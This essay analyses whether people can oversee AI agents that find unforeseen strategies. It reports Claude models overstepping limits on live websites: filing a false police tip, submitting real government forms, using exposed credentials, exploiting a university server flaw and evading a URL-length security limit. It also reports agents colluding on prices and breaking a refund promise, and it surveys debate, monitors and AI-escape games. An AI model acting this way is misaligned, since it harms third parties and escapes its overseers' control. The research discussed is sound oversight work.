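The method was an option surprise, because mathematicians could work with it once they saw it. By the end of October, *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors* (Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı, 2026) had already cited a collaborative online project on bounds for integer multiplication.

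### When the experts had believed the opposite

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among $n$ points on a flat surface. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a family of arrangements that beat the best known ones by a wide margin. Alberto explains in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this result showed the consensus among mathematicians had been wrong.

In October OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. A computer has to set yes-or-no switches so that they satisfy many conditions, each involving three switches. The hypothesis was that in the worst cases, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of switches. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* describes an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. Researchers had long presumed the hypothesis true,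 and many papers relied on it to argue that other problems were hard. Their reasoning may still be valid, but their conclusions have lost that support.

In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation quickly with the help of an ordinary table of yes-or-no answers. The October papers include a proof that a suitable table exists for every operation, the opposite of what most researchers expected.

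Experts had also been too optimistic about matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices. An $n$ by $n$ matrix has $n^2$ entries, and a long-standing conjecture held that people would eventually find ways to multiply two of them in little more than $n^2$ steps. In November OpenAI proved that the true exponent is 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices therefore takes about 5.6 million steps instead of one million. The AI system showed that the faster methods experts had hoped for don't exist.

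Many of the results confirmed what experts already thought. According to Aaronson, nobody seriously doubted the October theorem that random choices don't help a computer with very little memory. Most mathematicians also believed the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In these cases, only the proof could surprise experts. OpenAI's October paper proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Frank Calegari said no one had imagined proving the weaker version without also proving the full hypothesis (quoted in Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

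### Did the proofs make sense to people?

Within a week of the result on Erdős's distance problem, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, says that if a set of formulas for turning one list of numbers into another passes a certain test at every point, other formulas of the same kind can undo it. A counterexample is easy to check with algebra, by confirming that the formulas pass the test and give the same output for two different inputs. Fortune (2026) reports that Alpöge posted the result on a Sunday afternoon and others had verified it by Monday morning in London.

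In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), the mathematician Geordie Williamson contrasts the Jacobian counterexample with Alpöge's progress a month later on Hadamard matrices, which are grids of plus and minus ones with a special pattern. The counterexample showed mathematicians that they had been approaching the problem the wrong way, and they soon understood it. The advance on Hadamard matrices was also enormous, but it came with no indication of how anyone had achieved it.

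An AI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, never doubted that the conjecture was true, though many of her colleagues did. She described the proof's central construction as "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

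In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, or about 250,000 pages. The next day, the organisations that maintain the checking software and its main library announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof, Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann*.

The Riemann proof is better described as an option surprise with a very long explanation than as a mechanism surprise. Mathematicians looking at it are a little like a medieval householder in an air-conditioned room, who can feel that the machine works but can't say why. But the householder lacks facts about the physical world, while every line of the proof follows from rules that mathematicians already accept, so they could work out its main ideas without any outside information.

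People can also miss a discovery after it is published. OpenAI's November paper on matrices includes a proof that the number of logic gates a circuit needs to find duplicates in a list grows faster than the length of the list. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, called this kind of problem essentially a black hole for research since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced the result. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it while reading the paper, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had seen its importance. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) adds that Zamir thinks it may matter more than the matrix theorem.

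### Better ideas or more attempts?

Perhaps these systems succeed because they try more things than people do, and not because their ideas are better. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and used about three hours of computing per solution on average. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. A mathematician who spent one month on each of those problems would need about 333 years.

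In August, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten major mathematics problems, including whether a type of object called a non-sofic group exists. Two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, then proved in ordinary chats that such groups exist, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The older models could evidently have done this sooner if someone had asked, but the people who prompted them already knew that the answer was yes, which is a valuable hint.

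Breadth of knowledge also helped. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding it in OpenAI's solutions to two of the October problems, where he had not thought of using it. The two problems had almost nothing else in common. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* reports that many of the solutions joined ideas from distant fields, using more knowledge than any one person has.

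Only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) were counterexamples, which a machine can search for by trying huge numbers of cases. The data therefore don't support the more sceptical explanation that the models mainly search for counterexamples. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four.

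Persistence alone can't explain the results, because thousands of mathematicians had also been persistent. The Unique Games proof required a kind of code that nobody had thought of. The models seem to have combined wide reading and a huge number of attempts with skill at constructing proofs, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

AI systems still failed at most of what they tried. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 6% of the 4,000 it gave the model. Little effort went into each problem, so this is a lower limit on what the model could do.

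The search for elliptic curves of high rank also shows some limits, because the AI systems extended a human method. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 - 2$, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Nobody has settled whether ranks have a limit. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

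### Chips and gravitational-wave detectors

A physical design has to obey the laws of nature as well as the rules of logic, but engineers know some of those laws well enough to simulate them. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (Nature Communications, 2024), Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues took advantage of this to design the metal structures that guide high-frequency radio signals around a chip. Engineers normally start from a familiar shape, such as a loop or a straight line, and adjust its dimensions.

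Karahan and colleagues let a computer choose any pattern of small metal and empty squares. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares allows 2^400 patterns, or about 10^120, Shannon's estimate for the number of lines of play in chess. Fully simulating each pattern would take too long, so they trained a neural network to predict how a pattern would behave. A search program could then go through many patterns and produce a design in minutes. They had some of the designs manufactured, including a complete amplifier chip, and measured their performance.

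The patterns look random, and Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them. An engineer could not tell whether one would work by looking at it. But a simulator can check them, because they behave as known physics predicts, unlike Thompson's evolved circuit, which relied on undocumented properties of a particular chip. Sengupta also warned that the software sometimes proposes designs that don't work, which human engineers have to catch.

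Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari searched for new detector designs in *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Physical Review X, 2025). Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as the collision of two black holes. Detectors split a laser beam, send the two halves along tunnels several kilometres long, and compare them when they return. The researchers described a very general arrangement of lasers, mirrors and other parts, and had a program adjust all the arrangement's settings to make the simulated detector more sensitive.

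The program found many designs that outperformed the best human plan for a next-generation detector. The best would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of the universe for some types of event. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, they could detect those events nearly four times as far away. The researchers identified new physical ideas in some of the best designs, but could not explain all of them.

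Adhikari told Quanta Magazine in 2025 about one design that had at first looked like a mess. After months of work, the team realised that it sent light around an extra ring three kilometres long to reduce noise, using a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. This is a clear option surprise, and it resembles the V-2, whose liquid fuel was in the published literature before British experts ruled it out.

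Nobody has built any of these detectors, so confidence in them still rests on the model, whereas the chips have been measured. A simulation includes only the sources of noise its programmers know about, and Layzell's simulated oscillators show how misleading that can be.

The programs that searched for chip and detector designs had narrow goals and no general understanding of engineering. They went through options faster than people could and did not favor tidy shapes. In this respect they are more like the searches that produced Thompson's circuit than like the language models that wrote the October proofs.

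### Flaws in old software

Software lies between mathematics and the open world. A program follows exact rules, but it runs on real machines and must handle whatever input people send it. Programmers review important code for years and use automated tools to test it on vast amounts of random input.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, some of them decades old. In April it reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands more, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Another was in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

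These flaws are option surprises. Finding them didn't contradict what the programs' developers believed, because the developers knew that undiscovered flaws probably existed but didn't know where. Once someone reports a flaw, the developers can usually confirm it by running the program, and they can see what went wrong.

Anthropic's account of the search also suggests that Claude used both skill and stamina. Claude sometimes read the record of past fixes and looked for places where the same mistake remained. A good human reviewer would do that too, given time to read millions of lines of code. Random testing made far more attempts than Claude but involved no understanding of the code, which suggests that some skill was necessary.

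### Unintended actions on real websites

In all these cases, people had asked the systems to find something. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described what happened when Claude models took unrequested actions on live websites, both during tests and in the company's own work.

In July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page, on the Philadelphia police site, described an unsolved murder. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude submitted a tip through the site's form, leaving the name and contact fields blank. In the tip, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect.

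Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic thinks, based on the transcript, that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

The site marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They said that although their safeguards had limited the harm, an AI system posing as someone who knew about a homicide was no less serious.

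Other models submitted forms for different reasons. In one test, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form on the government's website. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that this happened several times. In another test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it sent several forms because it expected one more confirmation page. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them.

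Some models got around technical barriers. Claude Mythos 5 had to work out where someone had taken a photograph, and tried to use a local government's property map. It couldn't click through the site, so it found access credentials in a file that the site sends to every browser and used them to request the map data directly. Mythos 5 also obtained data from a state agency in a similar way, without paying the agency's fee, while a researcher at Anthropic was using it for ordinary work. Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a security flaw in the server, and used it to finish its calculations there. Several models used link shorteners to get past a limit on the length of web addresses that Anthropic had set as a security measure.

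Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. The company considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less serious than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September. In the incidents disclosed in July, Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that mistakenly gave the models internet access. One of the models stopped after identifying its target as real.

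Anthropic notified the White House and the agencies involved, cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and began changing Claude's training, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) and Search Engine Journal.

These actions are all easy to understand afterwards. A web developer would immediately recognise the trick with the map, and anyone can see how an instruction to perform example tasks could lead to a false tip. But the actions were option surprises for the people who wrote the instructions, who had listed several forbidden actions and left out a common one.

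Most of them aren't evidence of superior foresight either. The false tip achieved nothing, and Haiku 4.5 sent the other forms because it failed to predict what would happen when it pressed a button. The workarounds succeeded and required skill, particularly the one on the university's server, but a competent human hacker could have found them. Claude surprised Anthropic mainly by using methods that a careful employee would have known to avoid.

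### Running a small shop

Running a business requires an agent to keep making good decisions for months while customers, suppliers and competitors respond. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work.

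The shop lost money in its first month, and its customers seem to have shown more foresight than Claude. After a customer asked for a tungsten cube, Claude bought a stock of them and sold many at a loss. Staff talked it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind.

Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. With newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, the shop mostly made a profit, but customers could still mislead it. In one case, the agents were going to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for later delivery, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

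Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, well ahead of earlier models. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so the agent was still far from playing well. Later models are probably better.

Opus 4.6 did surprise its testers. In a version of the test where several agents compete, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices. It also promised a customer a refund, then decided not to send it. Shopkeepers have used both tricks for centuries, so the only surprise was that the model chose to use them.

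There is little evidence on whether AI agents can outplan people who adapt to them. A mathematical problem stays the same while a model works on it, and a software flaw remains until someone repairs it, but military enemies and business competitors study their opponents and change their plans. Project Vend had customers who responded, but it was one small shop whose customers were mostly employees of its owner. The competitors in Vending-Bench are other AI agents in a simulation. No published case shows an agent sustaining a strategy for months against capable people trying to defeat it, and winning by means they hadn't foreseen. Companies and armies might keep such a case secret, so the lack of published examples is only weak evidence that none exists.

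| Domain | Case | Grade of surprise | How easily people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Jacobian counterexample | option | very easily, with algebra |
| Mathematics | Faster multiplication | option | with effort, by following the proof |
| Mathematics | Riemann hypothesis | option, with a very long explanation | a computer can check it in hours, but understanding it may take years |
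| Physical design | Radio-frequency chips | option | easily, by simulating and then measuring them |
| Physical design | Gravitational-wave detectors | option | easily in simulation, but a real test means building one |
| Software | Old flaws in widely used code | option | usually easily, by running the program |
| Live websites | False police tip and workarounds | option | easily once someone finds the record, which took ten weeks for the tip |
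| Business | Price-fixing in a simulation | choice | easily, from the agents' messages |
| Business | A profitable shop | none | slowly, from months of accounts |
| War, politics and large companies | no published case of sustained success against people who respond | unknown | slowly, and nobody can rerun events to compare |

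## Can people judge a plan they could not have devised?

Mathematicians took less than a day to confirm the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, though nobody had found one in the previous 87 years. If overseers (the people, teams or systems that must approve, monitor or stop an agent's actions) can check an agent's plans that easily, it may not matter much that they could not have devised those plans themselves.

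### Checking and finding

To find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, someone can divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until they reach the 23rd prime, 83, which works. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but someone who started from the product would have about 10^297 primes to try. Faster methods exist, but the widely used RSA encryption is secure only if they remain impractical for numbers this large.

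Barak and Edelman think this pattern is common. They argue that a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simple verifier even if the reasoning was very hard to discover. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years and several scientific revolutions to discover, yet universities teach it to undergraduates whose brains are no better than those of the ancient Greeks. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike makes a similar point about software in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Programmers miss many bugs, but if a language model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, they can confirm the bug much more easily than find it themselves.

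In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky argues that people can't inspect a powerful system's outputs and tell whether the consequences will be good. The system considers options that people don't, and its outputs act on a world that people only partly understand. People could foresee all the effects of its plan, he says, only if it were much weaker than they are in that domain. They couldn't be sure of foreseeing all the effects even if the plan came from a human as smart as themselves who was trying to fool them.

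Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development.

Requiring an overseer to foresee *all* of a plan's effects is too strict, since nobody can do that for an ordinary law or company merger either. The overseer only needs to rule out the unacceptable effects. People can also understand what a better searcher finds, as programmers do when they repair a 27-year-old flaw that none of them had noticed. Yudkowsky's point about deception is harder to answer, because a dishonest adviser looks for a plan whose weaknesses the overseer will miss, whereas an honest one tries to make them easy to see.

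Checking can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, expects that if he thoroughly researched an ordinary household item, such as a keyboard, a chair or a refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For example, a desk and screen can seem fine but hold the user's neck at an awkward angle that causes pain much later.

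Some readers replied that a person who couldn't build a chair can still tell whether it's comfortable, and that noticing a chair's flaws takes less work than building a better one. This is a good defence of the claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one, but an overseer needs checking to be easy enough to catch the important flaws before the plan goes ahead. Wentworth points out that a single property people can't check is enough to cause a disaster if their survival depends on it.

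Another reader noted that computer scientists' intuitions about checking come largely from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Factoring is in NP, but choosing the refrigerator that best serves someone's long-term values isn't, because nobody can write down an exact test for success. Problems in NP are easy to check by definition, so they don't show that checking is easy for other problems.

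How hard a plan is to judge also depends on what the overseer is trying to confirm. One failing input is enough to prove that a program has a bug, but finding bugs never shows that none are left. A company that hires a contractor to write part of an app can quickly see whether the buttons work, but confirming that the code has no security holes may take more effort than writing it did.

### Proofs, devices and policies

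| Plan | What an overseer can verify beforehand | What needs a trial | Can people undo a failed trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof with a machine-checkable version | every step, by computer, and whether the theorem is the one they wanted | nothing, unless the theorem is about the physical world | yes, a failed check wastes only computing time |
| A device that people can test before use | the design calculations and simulations | wear, realistic conditions and anything the calculations leave out | usually, if they contain the test |
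| A policy that takes years to show its merit | its legality, its cost and the evidence for its first steps | its overall effect, including how people respond | rarely, because the time has gone and other people have reacted |

A machine-checkable proof comes closest to the factoring example. An overseer doesn't have to follow all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof to trust it, but someone has to read the statement it proves. Suppose a customer wants a sorting program and asks for proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and the proof will be valid.

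A proof about the physical world also depends on a description of that world. An engineer could have proved from the wiring diagram that Thompson's unconnected cells had no effect on his circuit. The proof would have been correct for the diagram, but the cells did affect the circuit on the actual chip.

Barak and Edelman use a bridge as their example of something people can test in advance. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers have standard ways to measure its strength before anyone builds it. They can load a model until it breaks and then build another. Such tests are most reliable when the designer isn't trying to cheat. A dishonest designer could write a program that passes every ordinary test but misbehaves when it receives one secret 64-bit number. At a million tests a second, trying every possible number would take about 585,000 years.

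Policies are much harder to judge. Suppose a policy raises a country's average growth from 2% to 2.5% a year, and growth in a typical year differs from the average by about 2 percentage points. After $n$ years, the measured average is uncertain by about $2/\sqrt{n}$ points. It would take 64 years for the 0.5-point improvement to be twice as large as this uncertainty. Even then, other changes over those decades could explain the difference. Barak and Edelman note that people can struggle to tell success from failure even in hindsight, and give the example of Jack Welch, who ran General Electric for two decades.

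An overseer can sometimes divide a policy into stages and demand a measurable result from each. A city could introduce a road charge in one district before extending it to the others. This limits the damage from a bad policy, but it also excludes any good policy that looks bad in its early stages. Barak and Edelman doubt the value of long-term strategies that have no short explanation. If they are wrong, overseers who insist on understanding each stage will give up some benefits.

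### Debate between AI systems

When a plan is too complicated for an overseer to check alone, a second AI system could point out the plan's flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two agents to compete in a zero-sum debate before a human judge. The agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, then the judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things.

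Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are advising a judge on where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the few arguments that the debaters expect to settle the matter. Similarly, a novice who can't evaluate a Go program's move can watch two copies of the program play out the rest of the game and count the score.

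The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues support it with a theorem about an idealised judge, a computer program that works reasonably fast. By checking answers directly, this judge can handle only problems in NP. By judging debates, it can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting prime numbers shows how this works:

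1. Alice claims that there are 50,847,535 primes up to a billion, which is one too many.
2. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong.
3. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, and Alice has to divide it in the same way.
4. After about 30 rounds, only one number is left. Alice is wrong about whether it is prime, and the judge can check.

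The judge does simple arithmetic and tests one number instead of a billion. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, so Bob can always find the wrong half, however much computing that takes. It also assumes that the judge always gets the last small question right, and that the debate can have as many rounds as it needs, as long as the number of rounds doesn't grow too fast with the size of the problem. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, because no real system can play perfectly.

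"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small experiment in which two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge, a third program, saw only six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. But the debaters couldn't lie about what a pixel showed, whereas an adviser can lie about many of the facts behind a business plan.

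### When nobody can find the flaw

Real debaters may know that an argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example about factoring. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows Alice and her opponent, Bob, that the claim is false, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains an actual factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor the number to know which. Each round divides the range he picks into ten more, so if he guesses, his chance of picking correctly in all 300 or so rounds is about 1 in 10^300.

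In this example, the judge could run the quick test, but most questions don't have one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that arguments of this kind also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

An earlier method, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), avoided the problem. In its debates, an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, they would have to document how and why every part works.

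The 2025 method, prover-estimator debate, lets the debaters examine only part of the argument:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides that subclaim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates those.
4. If Bob's new estimates don't fit his old one, Alice earns a reward, but only if she predicted the direction of the error. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

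Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither he nor Alice can tell which, he gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 percentage point. She therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

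An honest Alice is guaranteed a positive average reward if the argument can be broken down into steps that people can judge, she can answer every subquestion correctly, and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of changing, where $\rho$ is a fairly small number.

Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. Critics would have to overturn two of the eight to remove the majority. If they overturn two at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong and the majority is certain to disappear, so $\rho$ is 4. In a 12-step proof, one wrong step invalidates the proof. If one step, chosen at random, is wrong, each step has a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 12. The number of debates needed to train the agents grows roughly as $\rho^d$,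 where $d$ is the number of rounds. With five rounds, $\rho^d$ is about 1,000 for the drug studies and 250,000 for the proof.

Against a dishonest Alice, Bob can keep her average reward low even if her argument is unstable and nobody can answer her subquestions. But he needs more computation than she does, and the theorem's bound includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve, so the debaters have to split arguments into only a few pieces at a time.

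The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not how to find it. The procedure in the proof uses the right answers, which nobody has in a real debate, so developers would have to hope that training finds an equally good strategy. The guarantee also applies only on average, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular plan. The first version of the paper had an error in its definition of stability, which three additional authors found and fixed in the July 2026 version.

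An honest agent could therefore lose the debate over a good plan if every step has to work, as in a queen sacrifice that depends on an exact series of replies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for a machine-checkable proof instead when a mathematical argument is this delicate, but nobody has a comparable checker for delicate business or military plans.

### How often do weaker overseers succeed?

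In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the overseer becomes less capable relative to the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to stop a Houdini from escaping oversight. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, and rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini in each game. If two players' ratings in a game differ by 400 points, the lower-rated player should win about one game in 11.

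The researchers then estimated the overseer's chance of success when the system it oversees is 400 points higher in *general* ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | five villagers must identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | a judge must pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | an auditor must spot malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
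| Wargames | a monitor must stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

These figures already assume the best available arrangement, which can be a chain in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one and every step has to succeed. In Debate, a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so its much higher figure is less impressive than it looks.

The percentages are poor estimates of anyone's chance of controlling a real agent. The Houdinis were following instructions to misbehave, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. In Wargames, another language model determined what happened and often introduced the same fictional scientist. The hidden code was in short programs and often obvious to humans, so real attacks could be harder to detect. The models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

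The kind of task affects which side benefits more from extra ability, and this finding may carry over to people judging plans. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more than auditors because stronger models more often wrote malicious code that worked, though they were no better at hiding it. Overseers who can choose how an agent presents its work should therefore look for formats that favour the judge.

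Newer experiments give debate some support. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgements from people about unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. The participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy didn't improve. Initial accuracy was low partly because the researchers made sure that about half the judges began with a false belief. Guessing would have been right half the time, so individual judges were still not very reliable after the debate. Groups of judges with weighted votes did better, reaching 65.3%.

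With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with a critic that could agree or disagree with a proposed answer. Debate helped in three pairs, and in those the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation is plausible because a critic with no more knowledge than the judge can add little.

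The weakest judges may do better when advisers cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. It improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but made two stronger judges' results slightly worse. The method seems risky if the advisers might be dishonest, because they could agree on a falsehood. Debaters could secretly cooperate too, but at least one would have to give up a chance to win.

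### Which surprises defeat a judge?

A person surprised by an agent's choice can still judge it if they have time to work out where it leads. If this takes too much calculation, they can get help from a computer or a debate.

People can usually judge an option they hadn't thought of, as grandmasters showed when they learned from AlphaZero's moves. But a judge can understand an idea perfectly and still miss a flaw that someone has hidden in it. For example, a program with a secret 64-bit trigger might be based on an excellent idea that any programmer could follow.

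Mechanism surprises are the only kind that people inherently cannot judge by inspection, so the judge needs a trial or a teacher. The medieval householder could run the air conditioner and find out within minutes whether it cools the room. A teacher could also have the householder squeeze air in a closed tube and feel it get warm, then demonstrate the other missing facts one at a time. After enough lessons, the air conditioner would be only an option surprise.

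People can judge a plan they could not have devised if they can easily test the facts it depends on. But if an agent proposes a ten-year policy that depends on unfamiliar facts about how societies behave, the overseer cannot judge it by reading it or try it out in time, and has to either reject the policy or trust the agent.

Even a successful trial shows only the effects that people look for. The householder would feel the cold air but would not learn what the gas inside might do if it leaked. From the 1930s, manufacturers filled many refrigerators and air conditioners with chlorofluorocarbons, gases that worked well and seemed harmless. In 1974, chemists worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

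## How can an agent be overseen if its strategies cannot be listed in advance?

Nobody has time to judge every plan of an agent that takes thousands of actions a day, so its overseer has to set some rules beforehand. The most obvious way to do this is to list forbidden actions.

### Why lists of forbidden actions fail

Suppose an agent could do a job in 100,000 ways, of which 1,000 are harmful. The overseer thinks of 990 of these and blocks them. This works well against an agent that picks strategies at random, because its chance of picking a harmful one falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

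However, an agent that searches for what works best will choose one of the ten harmful strategies the overseer missed if those serve its aim better than the harmless ones. Blocking the other 990 only changes which harm it does.

Most agents can examine only some of their options. An agent that examines a random 1% of the remaining strategies has about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The chance rises to about 65% if it examines 10% of them, and to 99.9% if it examines half. A list that seemed adequate in tests of a weak agent may therefore give almost no protection against a stronger one.

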